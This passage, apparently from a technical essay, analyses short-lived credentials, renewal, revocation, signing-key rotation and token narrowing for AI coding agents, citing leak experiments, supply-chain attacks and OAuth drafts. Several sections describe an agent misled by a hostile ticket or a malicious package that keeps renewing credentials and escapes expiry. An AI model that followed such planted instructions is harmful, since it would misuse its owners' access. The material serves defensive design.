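Leaks to public sites take longer to exploit, and estimates vary a lot. Help Net Security's *The shocking speed of AWS key exploitation* (2024) describes a test in which Clutch Security, a vendor, left AWS keys on several sites. Attackers used the keys on GitHub and Docker Hub within minutes, those on Pastebin and the Python package registry within hours, and those on Reddit and Stack Overflow within one to five days. ThreatDown's *Gone in 60 seconds* reports that another firm, Cybenari, recorded fastest times of 127 seconds on GitHub and 50 minutes on Pastebin, but 6.9 days on Docker Hub, compared with minutes in Clutch's test.

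Entro Security's *LLMjacking in the Wild* describes a test with working AWS keys, each with access to a few services. NHI Mgmt Group reports that someone tried the keys after 17 minutes on average, and after nine at the fastest. Entro sells protection for such credentials, so it has an interest in alarming numbers.

The first use of a leaked key isn't always an attack, because security firms and researchers also scan public code and test the keys they find. A contributor to the SANS Internet Storm Center posted decoy keys to GitHub and received alerts within minutes, but almost all the attempts came from one company. A short delay before first use in these experiments may therefore measure how quickly a scanner works, whether or not it belongs to an attacker.

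The risk from a leak of the coding agent's fifteen-minute token depends heavily on where it leaks. If somebody finds it on GitHub after five minutes, the model gives a 67% chance that it still works and an average of 3.3 minutes of use. If a thief takes it from a server and uses it after ten seconds, the chance rises to 99% and the average to 7.3 minutes. A leak on a site where nobody looks for a day is harmless because the token has already expired.

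Expiry protects more against people who receive the credential later. In the CyberDesserts experiment, machines that had never contacted the decoy server used one of its credentials, so somebody must have passed it on. The machines were still testing it at least 17 hours after the researcher shut the server down, and it still worked because nobody had cancelled it. A one-hour credential would have expired long before then.

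### When the thief can ask for another

Everything so far assumes that the thief took one credential and has no further access to the container. Suppose instead that the coding agent installs a malicious package at 09:04, while preparing to run the tests. The package's code now runs inside the agent's container, so when the first token it steals expires, it can obtain a replacement just as the agent would.

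The malicious code can keep doing this until the platform deletes the container at 09:12. Just before then it can request one last fifteen-minute token and send it to a machine elsewhere, where it works until about 09:27. In general, the intruder has access for the rest of the container's life plus one credential lifetime:

| Credential lifetime | Access from inside the container | Access from elsewhere afterwards | Total |
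|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 8 minutes | 15 minutes | 23 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 8 minutes | 5 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 1 minute | 8 minutes | 1 minute | 9 minutes |

Shorter credential lifetimes limit how long an intruder can use a stolen credential outside the container, but an intruder inside it can keep using new credentials until the container stops. Even if each credential lasts one second, the intruder has eight minutes of access in a container that runs for eight more minutes, and weeks in one that runs for weeks. Proof of possession doesn't shorten that time, because the intruder can also use the private key.

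The same arithmetic applies when a hostile ticket misleads the agent without any break-in. The agent holds valid credentials and renews them normally, so expiry doesn't interrupt it.

Build jobs had this problem before agents did. They also start in a fresh environment, install packages written by strangers, and hold credentials for publishing code. In the Shai-Hulud 2 attack of 2025, attackers put malicious code into packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript. As soon as a machine installed one of the packages, the code ran, collected configuration files, and searched for secrets.

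GitGuardian later analysed the stolen data. Of 6,943 compromised machines, 59% were build runners, which compile and test code automatically, rather than people's own computers. The data contained 33,185 different secrets, and at least 3,760 still worked when the company checked. The working secrets included 581 GitHub personal access tokens, which often last for months.

Keeping the job short offered little protection here, since the theft happened during installation, near the start. Expiry is still worth having, because the attackers stole a large collection of secrets, and by the time of the analysis only those that still worked were of value to them. GitGuardian's figures don't show how many of the other 29,000 or so had expired, how many had been revoked, or how many the company couldn't test. They also don't show how many short-lived tokens the attackers used before they expired.

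Deleting the container after a one-off break-in hinders the intruder, who has to break in again. But if the malicious package is one of the project's listed dependencies, every new job installs it, and all forty coding agents would give the intruder new credentials each time they started.

Journal of Cyber Policy's *Clutch Security Uncovers How Attackers Exploit Secrets in Seconds* describes an experiment in which Clutch replaced secrets every hour and leaked each replacement. Attackers compromised them at the same rate as before. Clutch concludes that rotation gives a false sense of security, which goes somewhat further than the result supports. Under the model, an hourly secret will also usually work for a fast thief, but the thief loses it within the hour. Clutch's press release gives the number of compromises but not how long each one lasted. The experiment does show that replacing a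 credential achieves little while the leak stays open.

### Services that accept a credential too late

An expiry time in a token has no effect until a service checks it, and services check it in different ways. Clocks on different machines disagree slightly, so the JWT standard lets a receiver allow some leeway, usually no more than a few minutes. Two minutes of leeway adds 40% to the lifetime of a five-minute token but hardly matters for one that lasts a day.

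Some services check a credential only once. Mutual TLS checks certificates when a connection opens, and the connection can stay open after a certificate expires unless one side closes it. A service may also accept a token at login and then start its own session that expires later. The AWS exchange likewise grants an hour of cloud access for a Kubernetes token with one minute left.

Work that a thief has already started may also continue after the token expires. If the thief asks a database service at 09:14 to copy a large table to another account, the service checks the token when it receives the request. Whether it checks again before the copy finishes at 09:40 depends on its design.

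To find the real lifetime, an engineer therefore has to check every service on the path, including any that issue a second credential in exchange for the first. Even the issuer may set a different lifetime from the one requested, as happened with the year-long Kubernetes token.

### What a thief can do in a few minutes

Security Boulevard's *Attackers Used AI to Breach an AWS Environment in 8 Minutes* (2026) describes an intrusion that the security vendor Sysdig investigated. The attackers found AWS credentials in a public storage bucket, looked for accounts with administrator rights, and altered the code of a small program that ran on AWS. They executed the altered program eight minutes after stealing the credentials.

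These were test credentials for a user account, and Sysdig didn't test what expiry would have changed. But a fresh fifteen-minute credential would still have been valid after eight minutes. Code inside a cloud function also runs with the function's own permissions, so once the attackers could execute code there, they depended much less on the stolen credential. They eventually moved through 19 AWS identities. A five-minute credential would have expired before they ran the code, unless they had worked faster.

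The thieves might well have worked faster if they had needed to. In hrbrmstr's experiment, another group made 34 calls in one second, so the model's five calls a second is not an extreme rate. Most thieves today can expect a stolen AWS key to last for years, so they have little reason to hurry after the first test.

CyberDesserts recorded how quickly one thief used a stolen credential. The first call, 74 seconds after the theft, checked which account the credential belonged to. The thief tried storage a minute later, email after three to four minutes, and text notifications after five to six. If the credential had been stolen at the moment of issue and had expired after five minutes, the thief would have reached storage and perhaps email, but not notifications. A fifteen-minute credential would have lasted through the whole sequence.

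The damage possible in that time depends mainly on what the credential permits. Demir and colleagues found 119 working GitHub tokens, which together gave access to 9,720 repositories (a repository holds one project's code and its history). The tokens allowed changes to be pushed to all of these repositories and gave administrator rights to 7,942 of them. One token reached 3,496 repositories. Twenty tokens could publish software packages, and nine could delete repositories.

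A thief needs only seconds to push a malicious change or delete a repository. If the token can create a new key or add a user, the thief can replace temporary access with permanent access. The model's average usable time is a poor measure of these harms. It is a better measure when the thief is reading a large database or running up a bill for AI models, because each extra minute lets the thief read or spend a bit more.

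Expiry therefore protects the company best when the credential permits only limited actions that somebody can undo. The coding agent can propose changes but can't merge them, so a thief with its token can open a lot of pull requests in five minutes, but the reviewers can close them. If the token also allowed merging, the thief could put a backdoor into the invoice system in that time.

### Withdrawing a credential early

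Expiry cuts off a thief whom nobody has noticed. Revocation can act sooner, but somebody, or some program, has to detect the problem first.

When a company relies on logs to detect stolen credentials, revocation adds little protection for very short-lived credentials but a great deal for long-lived ones. AWS delivers logs of calls to its services about 5 to 15 minutes after each call, according to CyberDesserts, and the company's monitoring software needs more time to process them. By the time a suspicious call appears in the log, a five-minute credential has probably expired, while a 24-hour credential may still be valid for most of a day.

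Cloud providers can sometimes restrict a leaked key without waiting for the customer. Unit 42, the research team of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, left AWS keys on GitHub in 2023, and an attacker used them within five minutes. AWS had automatically applied a quarantine policy that limited what the attacker could do, and the researchers had to remove it to observe the rest of the operation. But an attacker may still be able to log in with a quarantined key. Truffle Security found 929 working keys that AWS had already flagged as compromised, some more than three years earlier.

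An administrator can deny every temporary AWS session issued before a chosen time. Suppose the company discovers at 09:20 that someone has copied the coding agent's AWS credentials, which expire at 10:11. The platform team adds a rule to the agent's role that denies all sessions issued before 09:20. The stolen credentials stop working, along with those of every other agent that uses the role. The legitimate agents can exchange their Kubernetes tokens again for new credentials and continue working.

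If the thief also copied the Kubernetes token, they can exchange it for a new AWS session, because AWS checks the token offline and will accept it until 10:00. The rule doesn't cover this session because it starts after 09:20. The team also has to block the exchange, for example by changing the role's trust policy, but that would stop the other agents too.

Token introspection lets a service check each token it receives with the issuer. The issuer returns whether the token is still active and what it permits, so a cancelled token can fail at the next request. As with Kubernetes' TokenReview function, each check needs a call to the issuer and fails if the issuer is down. A service can make fewer calls by caching each response for a minute, but a cancelled token may then keep working for up to a minute.

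With continuous access evaluation, the service checks tokens itself, and the issuer or another system sends it a message when something changes. For example, an administrator might have ended a session, the risk to an account might have risen, or somebody might seem to be reusing a copied token. Kasselman and colleagues recommend the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework for these messages. After receiving one, the service should discard the token, reduce the token's permissions or check its own rules again.

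This method lets a company issue longer-lived tokens, because it can withdraw them before they expire. An agent with an eight-hour task could keep one token throughout if every service it calls reacts to the withdrawal messages. A service that doesn't subscribe to them will accept the token for the full eight hours, even if the company has withdrawn it. The draft requires services to act on a withdrawal "without undue delay" but gives no figure that an engineer could use in a model.

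All these methods need a trigger, and agents provide many. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, argues that withdrawing an agent's access is harder than withdrawing a departing employee's. The triggers it lists include the end of the task, a change of model or prompt, the removal of a tool, a leaked credential, an unusual pattern of calls, and hostile instructions in what the agent has read. The platform can easily report that a task has ended. For the coding agent, revoking the token at that point could close the three-minute gap between the container's deletion at 09:12 and the token's expiry at 09:15. Hostile instructions are much harder to detect, and the agent may have followed them before anyone notices.

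Cancelling a token isn't enough if the intruder is still inside the container, because the intruder can request another. The issuer has to refuse the request, or the platform has to delete the container. Kasselman and colleagues want the issuer to reassess the agent and its environment at each renewal, so that a decision to cut off an agent takes effect within one credential lifetime. But the malicious package at 09:04 didn't change the pod, the service account or the image, so an issuer that checks only those will keep renewing the credential.

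## Renewing credentials and replacing keys

Engineers use "rotation" to mean an issuer replacing a short-lived credential with a fresh one, but they also use it for three other tasks. "We rotate every hour" is therefore unclear unless the company specifies what it rotates.

| What changes | How often | Whom it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| A short-lived credential | Every few minutes or hours, automatically | Someone who copied one credential and can't get the next |
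| A long-lived secret, such as an API key | Every few weeks or months, often by hand | Someone who holds an old copy that nobody noticed |
| A refresh token | At each use | A thief who uses the same token as the real program |
| The issuer's signing key | Every few weeks to every few years | Someone who stole the key and can forge credentials |

Renewal is a clearer name for replacing a short-lived credential.

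### API keys and refresh tokens

If a company changes an API key every ninety days, a stolen copy works for at most ninety days. Changing the key safely takes three steps: create a second key, move every program to it, and cancel the old one. It's easy to stop after the second step because the programs all work by then, but any stolen copy of the old key still works too.

Refresh tokens come from OAuth. Suppose the developer has approved the coding agent's access to her account on the ticket tracker. The tracker's authorization server gives the agent an access token that lasts a few minutes and a refresh token that lasts much longer. The agent sends the refresh token only to that server, which returns a new access token. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues) warns that refresh tokens attract thieves because each one carries all the access the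 user granted.

RFC 9700 is the IETF's current advice on OAuth. For programs that can't securely store a secret of their own, it requires the server either to tie the refresh token to a private key or to replace the token at each use. With replacement, the agent sends refresh token A, and the server cancels A and returns token B. If anyone sends A again, the server has evidence that two parties hold it. The server can't tell which one is the thief, since the thief may have used A first and left the agent with the cancelled copy. It therefore cancels B as well, and the developer has to approve the agent again.

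Detection depends on both the legitimate client and the thief using the tokens. Duende Software (2024), a vendor of identity software, describes how a thief can avoid detection by watching the replacements until they stop and then using the last token. The thief gets this opportunity when a person closes a browser or a platform deletes a container. If a malicious package copies every refresh token the coding agent receives, the thief can start using the last one at 09:13, when the agent no longer exists and so can't send it again.

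Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend that refresh tokens expire after a period of inactivity, whose length the server's operator chooses. They set no maximum lifetime for the whole chain of replacements, so a thief who requests a new token every few minutes can keep the chain from expiring. The platform could end the chain by revoking the refresh token when it deletes the container. Companies also have to check which recommendations their software enforces. Django OAuth Toolkit's *RFC 9700 Security Best Current Practice* explains that this Python library has a switch for each of the RFC's recommendations, all currently off by default.

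### Renewal at half of the lifetime

A program that waits until its credential expires before asking for another will fail if the issuer is even slightly slow. SPIRE therefore renews certificates halfway through their lifetime, according to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference*. The default lifetime is about an hour, according to the technical blog youngju.dev (2026).

An agent that watches the company's servers all day might have a certificate valid from 09:00 to 10:00. At 09:30 the node agent creates a new private key and obtains a certificate that lasts until 10:30. The program uses the new certificate for new connections, but the old one remains valid until 10:00. This overlap lets requests already on their way succeed, and it leaves half an hour for retries if the issuer doesn't respond at 09:30. However, a thief who copies the old certificate and key at 09:29 can use them for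 another 31 minutes, even though the company replaces them a minute after the theft.

Clock errors reduce the overlap. If the receiver's clock is three minutes fast, it rejects a five-minute credential two minutes after issue. The program renews after two and a half minutes, so its calls fail for the last 30 seconds of every cycle, or a fifth of the time, which would be hard to diagnose. With a one-hour credential, the same clock error does no harm, because the program switches 27 minutes before the receiver would reject the old credential. A slow clock can make the receiver reject a new credential as not yet valid, so issuers often set the start time slightly in the past. Leeway at the receiver helps with both errors but lengthens the credential's real lifetime.

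### What renewal costs for 10,000 containers

Suppose 10,000 containers run continuously, each with its own credential, and renew at half of the lifetime. If the renewals are evenly spread, the issuer's load is:

```
issuances per second = containers / (lifetime / 2)
```

If 10,000 credentials with a one-hour lifetime are each renewed at the halfway point, the issuer handles 10,000 / 1,800, or about 5.6, renewals a second. If the issuer fails, no credential expires in the first 30 minutes, because each has at least half its lifetime left. They then expire steadily over the next 30 minutes.

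| Lifetime | Issuances per second | First credentials lapse after | All have lapsed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 0.23 | 12 hours | 24 hours |
| 60 minutes | 5.6 | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 22 | 7.5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 67 | 2.5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 1 minute | 333 | 30 seconds | 1 minute |

A modern server can produce thousands of signatures a second, so 67 a second isn't many, although each issuance may also involve a network call, a check of the workload and a log entry. The 2.5 minutes are a bigger problem, because few engineers could read an alert, log in and repair an issuer in that time. A company that chooses five-minute credentials therefore needs an issuer that almost never stops.

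hoop.dev, a vendor of access software, nevertheless calls five minutes "a reasonable default" for the tokens its agent uses.

The calculation is different for containers as short-lived as the coding agent's. If 10,000 are running at any moment and each lasts twelve minutes, the company starts about 14 a second. With a one-hour credential, no container needs a renewal, so the issuer issues only those 14 a second. With a five-minute credential, renewed halfway through its lifetime, each container needs five, and the load rises to 69 a second. Any lifetime of 24 minutes or more produces the same load as an hour.

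During an outage, the twelve-minute jobs that hold one-hour credentials finish normally, but new jobs can't get an identity. After ten minutes, more than 8,000 jobs have failed to start. SPIRE reduces this problem for certificates, because a node agent may already have cached one for the new container. Other systems need the issuer each time. In the software sold by Defakto, Kasselman's employer, every new credential requires a round trip to the server.

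An administrator can set how long an issuer outage SPIRE's certificates should be able to outlast. The minimum is 24 hours, and the setting takes effect only if the certificate lifetime is at least 12 hours longer. A company that wants to keep working through a day-long outage therefore needs certificates that last at least 36 hours, which gives a thief a long time to use a stolen one. The setting doesn't apply to JWT-SVIDs.

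Credentials can also lapse after the issuer has recovered. When a SPIRE node agent can't reach the server, it waits 5 seconds before retrying, then increases the wait by 50% after each failure, up to 4 minutes by default. After about 10 minutes of failures, it may wait up to 4 minutes after the server recovers before retrying. The SPIFFE project acknowledges that some deployments can't tolerate this delay, and lets administrators shorten the wait. If a node agent is cut off for so long that its list of trusted issuer keys is out of date, it can no longer verify the server, and by default someone has to restore it by hand.

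Automatic renewal prevents outages that happen when everyone forgets about a certificate for a year and it expires. But it also makes every workload depend on the issuer, and shorter lifetimes leave less time to restore a failed issuer before credentials expire. Expiry can therefore still cause downtime, although Kasselman and colleagues claim that short-lived credentials remove this risk.

### Replacing the issuer's signing key

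Receivers check tokens with the issuer's public keys, which the issuer publishes as a list called a key set. Each token's header contains the ID of the key that signed it. Most receivers keep a copy of the list and refresh it from time to time. The issuer can't simply swap one key for another, because the copies would be out of date and some tokens signed with the old key would still be in use.

*JWT Deep Dive*, an online course page, sets out the usual order. Suppose tokens last an hour and every receiver refreshes its copy at least once an hour:

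1. At 08:00 the issuer adds the new public key to the list but continues to sign with the old one.
2. At 09:00 every receiver has the new key, and the issuer begins to sign with it.
3. At 10:00 the last token signed with the old key expires, and the issuer removes the old key from the list.
4. By 11:00 every receiver has dropped the old key.

If the issuer starts signing with the new key too early, receivers with old copies of the issuer's key set may reject valid tokens. Removing the old key too early has the same result. Removing it late breaks nothing, so nobody complains, but anyone who has stolen it can keep using it.

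Microsoft removed a key too early on 15 March 2021. Azure Active Directory, its identity service for organisations, automatically deleted signing keys that were no longer in use. Engineers had marked one key "retain" to support a complicated migration between clouds, but according to Microsoft's *Preliminary RCA* (2021), a bug caused the system to delete it anyway. The published list of keys changed at 19:00 UTC. As applications picked up the new list, they stopped trusting tokens signed with the deleted key. Users lost access to Teams, Exchange, the Azure portal and other services.

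Microsoft took two hours to restore the key to the list, finishing at 21:05, but applications recovered only as they refreshed their cached copies. Some storage services kept using the bad list until Microsoft forced a refresh, and the company didn't declare the incident over until 09:25 the next morning. A backup system could still issue tokens, but this didn't help because receivers checked them against the same published list. Microsoft had already finished new safeguards for adding keys, and those for removing them were due in the middle of the year.

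### When someone steals the signing key

A thief who copies the private key that the company's issuer signs with can forge a token that names `coding-agent` or the payment service as its subject, and can choose when it expires. If receivers refuse tokens that last longer than five minutes, the thief can sign a new one every five minutes. Proof of possession doesn't help either, because the thief can put their own public key in the forged token. The thief also avoids attestation, because they don't need to contact the issuer.

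Short token lifetimes don't protect against someone who holds the signing key, because the holder can issue new tokens until receivers stop trusting the key.

In May 2023 a hacking group known as Storm-0558, which investigators link to the Chinese government, began reading email with tokens it had forged using a Microsoft key from 2016 that still worked. The group got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US Secretary of Commerce, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. These figures come from the official US inquiry, the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

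The key belonged to Microsoft's system for consumer accounts and should not have opened any organisation's mailbox. A flaw in how Exchange Online checked tokens allowed it to. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. However, it still replaced consumer keys by hand, and in 2021 it stopped doing so altogether after a major cloud outage linked to the manual process. No alert existed to warn anyone about old keys. (The Board doesn't name the outage. The one on 15 March began in an automated system, so it may well have been a different one.)

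Microsoft investigated 46 theories of how the group got the key, but when the Board finished its review, the company still didn't know how or when the theft happened, so nobody can be sure that a replacement key is safe from the same thief. The Board concluded that the 2016 key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept replacing keys by hand, automated the job, or set up alerts for old keys.

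The Board recommends replacing signing keys automatically, for example every month, and storing them in isolated hardware. It also recommends giving each key a narrower scope, so that a stolen key opens fewer accounts. To catch forgeries, it proposes that the issuer record each token in a database and that services accept only tokens they find there. Google has rebuilt much of its identity system this way. But the Board notes that outside services that rely on a cloud provider's identity system can't do this, and agents often call services that belong to other companies.

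Short token lifetimes do help the company recover from a stolen signing key. According to Defakto's documentation on signing key rotation, when an administrator marks a key as compromised, node agents replace certificates after a random delay of up to 60 seconds, so that they don't all contact the issuer at once. But the agents keep no record of the JWTs they have handed out, so they can't replace those, and the tokens stay valid for their full lifetime, 24 hours by default. If the company stops trusting the old key immediately, legitimate programs' tokens stop working before they expire. If it waits for those tokens to expire, the thief can use the key for another day. With five-minute tokens, the company would have to wait only five minutes.

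US guidance on renewing credentials and replacing keys is still in draft. Galluzzo and Regenscheid (2025) wrote it for federal agencies and cloud providers, and NIST took comments until 30 January 2026. *NIST IR 8587 (Initial Public Draft) analysis* (Łaskawiec, 2026) compares the draft with Keycloak, an open-source identity server. The draft suggests replacing signing keys automatically, but at the time of the comparison this was still a request in Keycloak's backlog.

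### The right to renew

Even if a company runs its issuer perfectly and protects the signing key, an agent with five-minute credentials can keep the same access indefinitely by renewing them. The agent that watches the servers receives a credential at 09:00, another at 09:02:30, and so on for as long as it runs. Each credential expires on time, but the agent's permission to request the next one has no expiry date.

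That permission consists of settings such as SPIRE's registration entry, the Kubernetes service account and the cloud role's trust policy. It's better than a static key because nobody can copy it out of a log, the issuer can record each use, and an administrator can withdraw it in one place. But it is a standing permission, and an audit that only checks how long credentials last will miss it. The company also has to know who can ask for a renewal, what the issuer checks each time, and what would make it refuse.

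Defenders of short lifetimes reply that the issuer can reassess the agent at each renewal. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues would let the result change which name the agent gets or how long the credential lasts. Reassessment would catch an altered image or a container on the wrong machine but, as with the malicious package, not an agent misled by a hostile ticket. The draft also lets each company choose what evidence to check, and some renewals involve very little evidence. According to SPIFFE, when a SPIRE node agent starts with a join token, the server validates the token once, issues a credential and then rotates that credential. Access gained with a single-use token can therefore continue for months.

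To stop a misled agent, the issuer would need evidence about its behaviour, such as a sudden burst of calls to a system not mentioned in the ticket. However, each false alarm would cut off a working agent within minutes.

A maximum session length can end an intruder's access even if nobody detects the intrusion. The company could decide that no coding job may hold credentials for more than 30 minutes, however often it renews them. If an intruder keeps the container running past 09:12, access still ends at 09:30. The issuer has to shorten the last credential to fit, because a fifteen-minute one issued at 09:29 would otherwise last until 09:44. The limit also has to apply to something the agent can't restart, or the program could get around it by requesting an identity again and beginning a new session. SPIRE's entry for `coding-agent` wouldn't work, because it covers every copy and has no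 start time. A Kubernetes token identifies the pod, so an issuer could look up the pod's age and refuse to issue credentials once it passes 30 minutes.

It's hard to choose a time limit for an agent's access because jobs vary so much in length. Most tickets may take twelve minutes, while a few may take three hours. An agent that reaches the limit halfway through moving a database can leave it in a worse state than before. But a limit long enough for the longest job also gives an intruder who takes over a short job plenty of time to misuse its access.

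Ending renewal when the task ends would fit each job better, as long as the agent doesn't decide when that is. Kasselman and colleagues describe agents as systems in which either the model or the agent's own program determines when the work is finished, so a misled agent could just continue. The signal has to come from outside the agent, for example from the code host when it receives the pull request, or from the ticket tracker when somebody closes the ticket. The platform can then delete the container and tell the issuer to refuse further renewals and revoke any refresh tokens. If the reviewer asks for changes, the platform starts a new container with a new session.

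The agent that monitors the servers runs continuously, so its access can't be set to expire when its task ends. The company can instead require an engineer to approve another eight hours of access at the start of each shift. This reminds someone three times a day that the agent has standing permission, although engineers may soon start approving it without checking.

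## Narrowing what a token permits

When an engineer approves another eight hours for the agent that monitors the servers, she decides how long it keeps its access but not what it can do. Besides limiting a token's lifetime, an issuer can limit its audience (the services meant to accept it) and its scope (the actions it permits), require the caller to also hold a private key, and restrict the token to a single transaction.

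Suppose the company has configured its issuer carelessly, and at 09:00 the coding agent receives a bearer token with these contents:

```
{
  "sub": "coding-agent",
  "aud": "company.example",
  "scope": "repo:write",
  "exp": 1791367200
}
```

The scope `repo:write` lets the holder read and change every repository until 10:00. The company's build server and package registry accept the same audience as the code host, and they treat the scope as permission to start builds and publish packages. To fix the date format on the invoice page, the agent only needs to push to one branch of the `invoices` repository and open a pull request from it.

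### Exchanging a broad token for a narrower one

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define a standard way to trade one token for another, known as RFC 8693. At 09:02, a program that holds the broad token sends it to the company's authorization server and describes the token it wants:

```
grant_type          urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
subject_token       (the one-hour token)
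subject_token_type  urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
audience            company-code-host
scope               invoices:write
```

The server authenticates the program, checks the old token and applies the company's policy. It can then return a token that only the code host accepts and that covers only the `invoices` repository. The request has no field for a lifetime, so the server has to set the ten-minute limit. In the standard's example, a service exchanges a token it received from a caller for one that works at a single backend system for one minute.

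The standard allows a server to skip authenticating the program, but warns that anyone who steals a token could then exchange it for others.

A token requested for several targets can permit more than the agent needs. Suppose an agent needs to write to the repository `invoices` and read the shared repository `dates`. If it requests both actions and both repositories together, the new token permits every combination, including writing to `dates`. The agent can avoid this by requesting a separate token for each repository, with only the action it needs there.

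A scope is only a string, and each service defines its own. `invoices:write` works only if the code host recognises it, and squeezing a branch name into the string would be clumsy. Another IETF standard, Rich Authorization Requests, lets a program describe the access it wants as structured data:

```
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "repository_access",
  "repository": "invoices",
  "branch": "agent/ticket-4812",
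  "actions": ["push", "open_pull_request"]
}]
```

The code host still has to interpret and enforce each field. Code hosts commonly enforce branch limits through repository settings instead of token fields. The company could use such a setting to let `coding-agent` push only to branches whose names begin with `agent/`, but all forty copies could still push to each other's branches.

Exchanging a token doesn't cancel the old one. If the coding agent makes the exchange itself, its container holds both tokens, and a malicious package will take the broad one. Narrowing then limits the damage if the agent prints the new token into a log, but not if an intruder gets into the container. The company has to make the exchange somewhere the agent's code can't reach, such as a credential broker, so that the broad token never enters the container.

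Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a user called Alice asks an agent to summarise a document. In outline, a proxy intercepts her request before it reaches the agent, exchanges her login token at a Keycloak server, and passes on a new token that names both Alice and the agent. The document service then allows only what both Alice's access and the agent's policy permit. Alice's access covers engineering and finance documents, so she can't read personnel files by choosing the agent that summarises them. However, Red Hat hadn't yet covered how to turn such a token into a credential that GitHub or Amazon's storage service accepts, which it calls the "last mile" problem.

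### Tokens that a holder can narrow alone

Token exchange requires a call to the authorization server each time. The holder of a macaroon, a type of token introduced in 2014, can add restrictions to it without contacting the issuer. Macaroons rely on HMAC, a function that combines a key and a message into a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the key or recover the key from the code.

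In this version of the example, the code host issues the token and keeps a secret root key. It gives the company's platform a token ID and the code s0, and the platform then adds three restrictions:

```
s0 = HMAC(root key, token ID)
s1 = HMAC(s0, "repository = invoices")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "branch = agent/ticket-4812")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "time before 09:12")
```

Each code is the key for the next. The platform gives the agent the token ID, the text of the three restrictions, and s3. When the agent pushes its change, the code host starts from the root key, repeats the calculation, and compares its result with s3. It then checks that the push satisfies all three restrictions. To remove the branch restriction, the agent would need s1 to compute a new code, and it can't derive s1 from s3.

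The agent can still add a fourth restriction. If it starts a second agent (a sub-agent) for a smaller part of the job, such as finding out how other pages format dates, it can add "read only" and hand over the restricted token without contacting the code host.

Although a holder can't widen a macaroon, nothing forces the holder to narrow it, so a misled agent could hand over its own token unchanged. If the platform puts s0 in the container along with s3, an intruder will use s0. A macaroon is also a bearer token, usable by anyone who obtains it, unless one of its restrictions requires more than possession. And the code host has to understand every restriction, which Surapani and colleagues identify as an obstacle when agents and services come from different companies.

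Anyone who checks a macaroon needs the root key, which can also create unrestricted macaroons. That is acceptable when one company issues and checks its own tokens, but risky when many services must check them. Biscuit tokens avoid the problem with public-key signatures. The issuer signs the first block of the token, each holder can append another signed block, and any service can check the whole chain with the issuer's public key. The blocks contain rules in Datalog, a small logic language, and a holder's additions can only reduce what the token permits.

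### Requiring a key as well as a token

A thief who copies the narrowed token from a log can still push to the agent's branch, unless the code host also requires proof of possession. Two IETF standards provide this for OAuth access tokens: RFC 8705, which binds tokens to certificates, and RFC 9449, which defines DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession). The WIMSE group's draft proof tokens do the same for workload identities.

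| Method | What the token contains | What the caller sends with it | What the service checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate-bound token | A hash of the caller's certificate | The certificate and proof of its key, when the TLS connection opens | Whether the certificate matches the hash |
| DPoP | A hash of the caller's public key | A signed message with the public key, HTTP method, web address, time, a unique ID and a hash of the token | The signature, and whether the message matches the token and the request |
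| WIMSE proof token | The caller's public key | A signed message with an audience, an expiry, a unique ID and a hash of the token | The signature, and whether the message matches the token and the service |

Certificate-bound tokens suit a container that already has a SPIFFE certificate. Each token is bound to a hash of the whole certificate, so the agent needs a new access token each time SPIRE renews the certificate. If several copies of the agent share a certificate, a token bound to it works for any of them. A proxy that terminates TLS breaks the check unless it passes the certificate on in a form the service trusts.

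Proxies don't interfere with DPoP and WIMSE messages. A DPoP message covers the request's method and address but not its body, so someone who intercepts a push could send different content to the same address with the same message, unless the service rejects repeated IDs. Kasselman and colleagues also list HTTP Message Signatures, which sign a hash of the content.

The malicious package that runs at 09:04 could use the private key to sign DPoP messages dated 09:06, 09:08 and 09:10, then send them with the token to another machine, which could use the token at those times without a copy of the key. A service can prevent this by requiring each message to include a recent random value that the service supplied. The company can also keep the key in a security chip, which stops the package from copying the key, but the package can still use the key while the package remains in the container.

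A WIMSE proof token can include hashes of other tokens that accompany the request. The service can then check that the caller meant to send them together, so a thief can't combine tokens from different requests.

### Tokens for a single transaction

Even with a key, the narrowed token permits any number of pushes to the branch. A transaction token permits only one operation, but the agent doesn't usually hold it, because it circulates inside the service that the agent calls.

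Large services often pass a request through several internal programs. When the coding agent pushes its change, one program at the code host may receive the request, another may store the files and a third may start a build. If the first program forwards the agent's access token to the others, any of them could leak it in a log or a crash report. Kasselman and colleagues point out that whoever finds the token could start a new transaction or change the details of an existing one.

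The draft by Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman (2026), in *Transaction Tokens*, replaces the access token at the point where the request enters:

1. The agent sends its access token to the code host's public interface.
2. The interface passes the token to a transaction token service. It also sends the scope it needs and details of the request, such as the branch, the commit and the caller's network address.
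3. The transaction token service checks the access token and returns a signed JWT that contains those details.
4. Each internal program checks the signature and uses the details to decide whether to do its part.

Someone who finds the transaction token in an internal log can't use it to push a different commit, as long as the internal programs check that the commit being pushed matches the one in the token. That person might still be able to repeat the same push, which does little harm, but repeating a payment would be harmful.

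Under the draft, transaction tokens are expected to last minutes or less, but one may outlive the access token behind it. If the agent pushes at 09:11 with an access token that expires at 09:12, the code host's policy may allow the transaction token to last until 09:14. The service must not issue a transaction token if the access token has expired.

Transaction tokens are close to becoming a standard. The IETF (2026) invited final comments on version 08 from its OAuth working group until 10 April, and version 11 followed on 30 July. According to the draft's record, the group has now reached consensus but still has to write its summary for the IETF's steering group. It aims to submit the draft in December. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes a version for AI agents, but no working group has adopted it.

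### What each step leaves

The table applies the steps, in order, to the one-hour token. It assumes that the agent runs until 09:12, that the broad token never entered the container, and that a misled agent does not share its token. If the agent sends the token to an attacker, the middle column's entries for a thief apply to that attacker.

| Token after each step | What a thief with a copy can do | What a misled agent can do |
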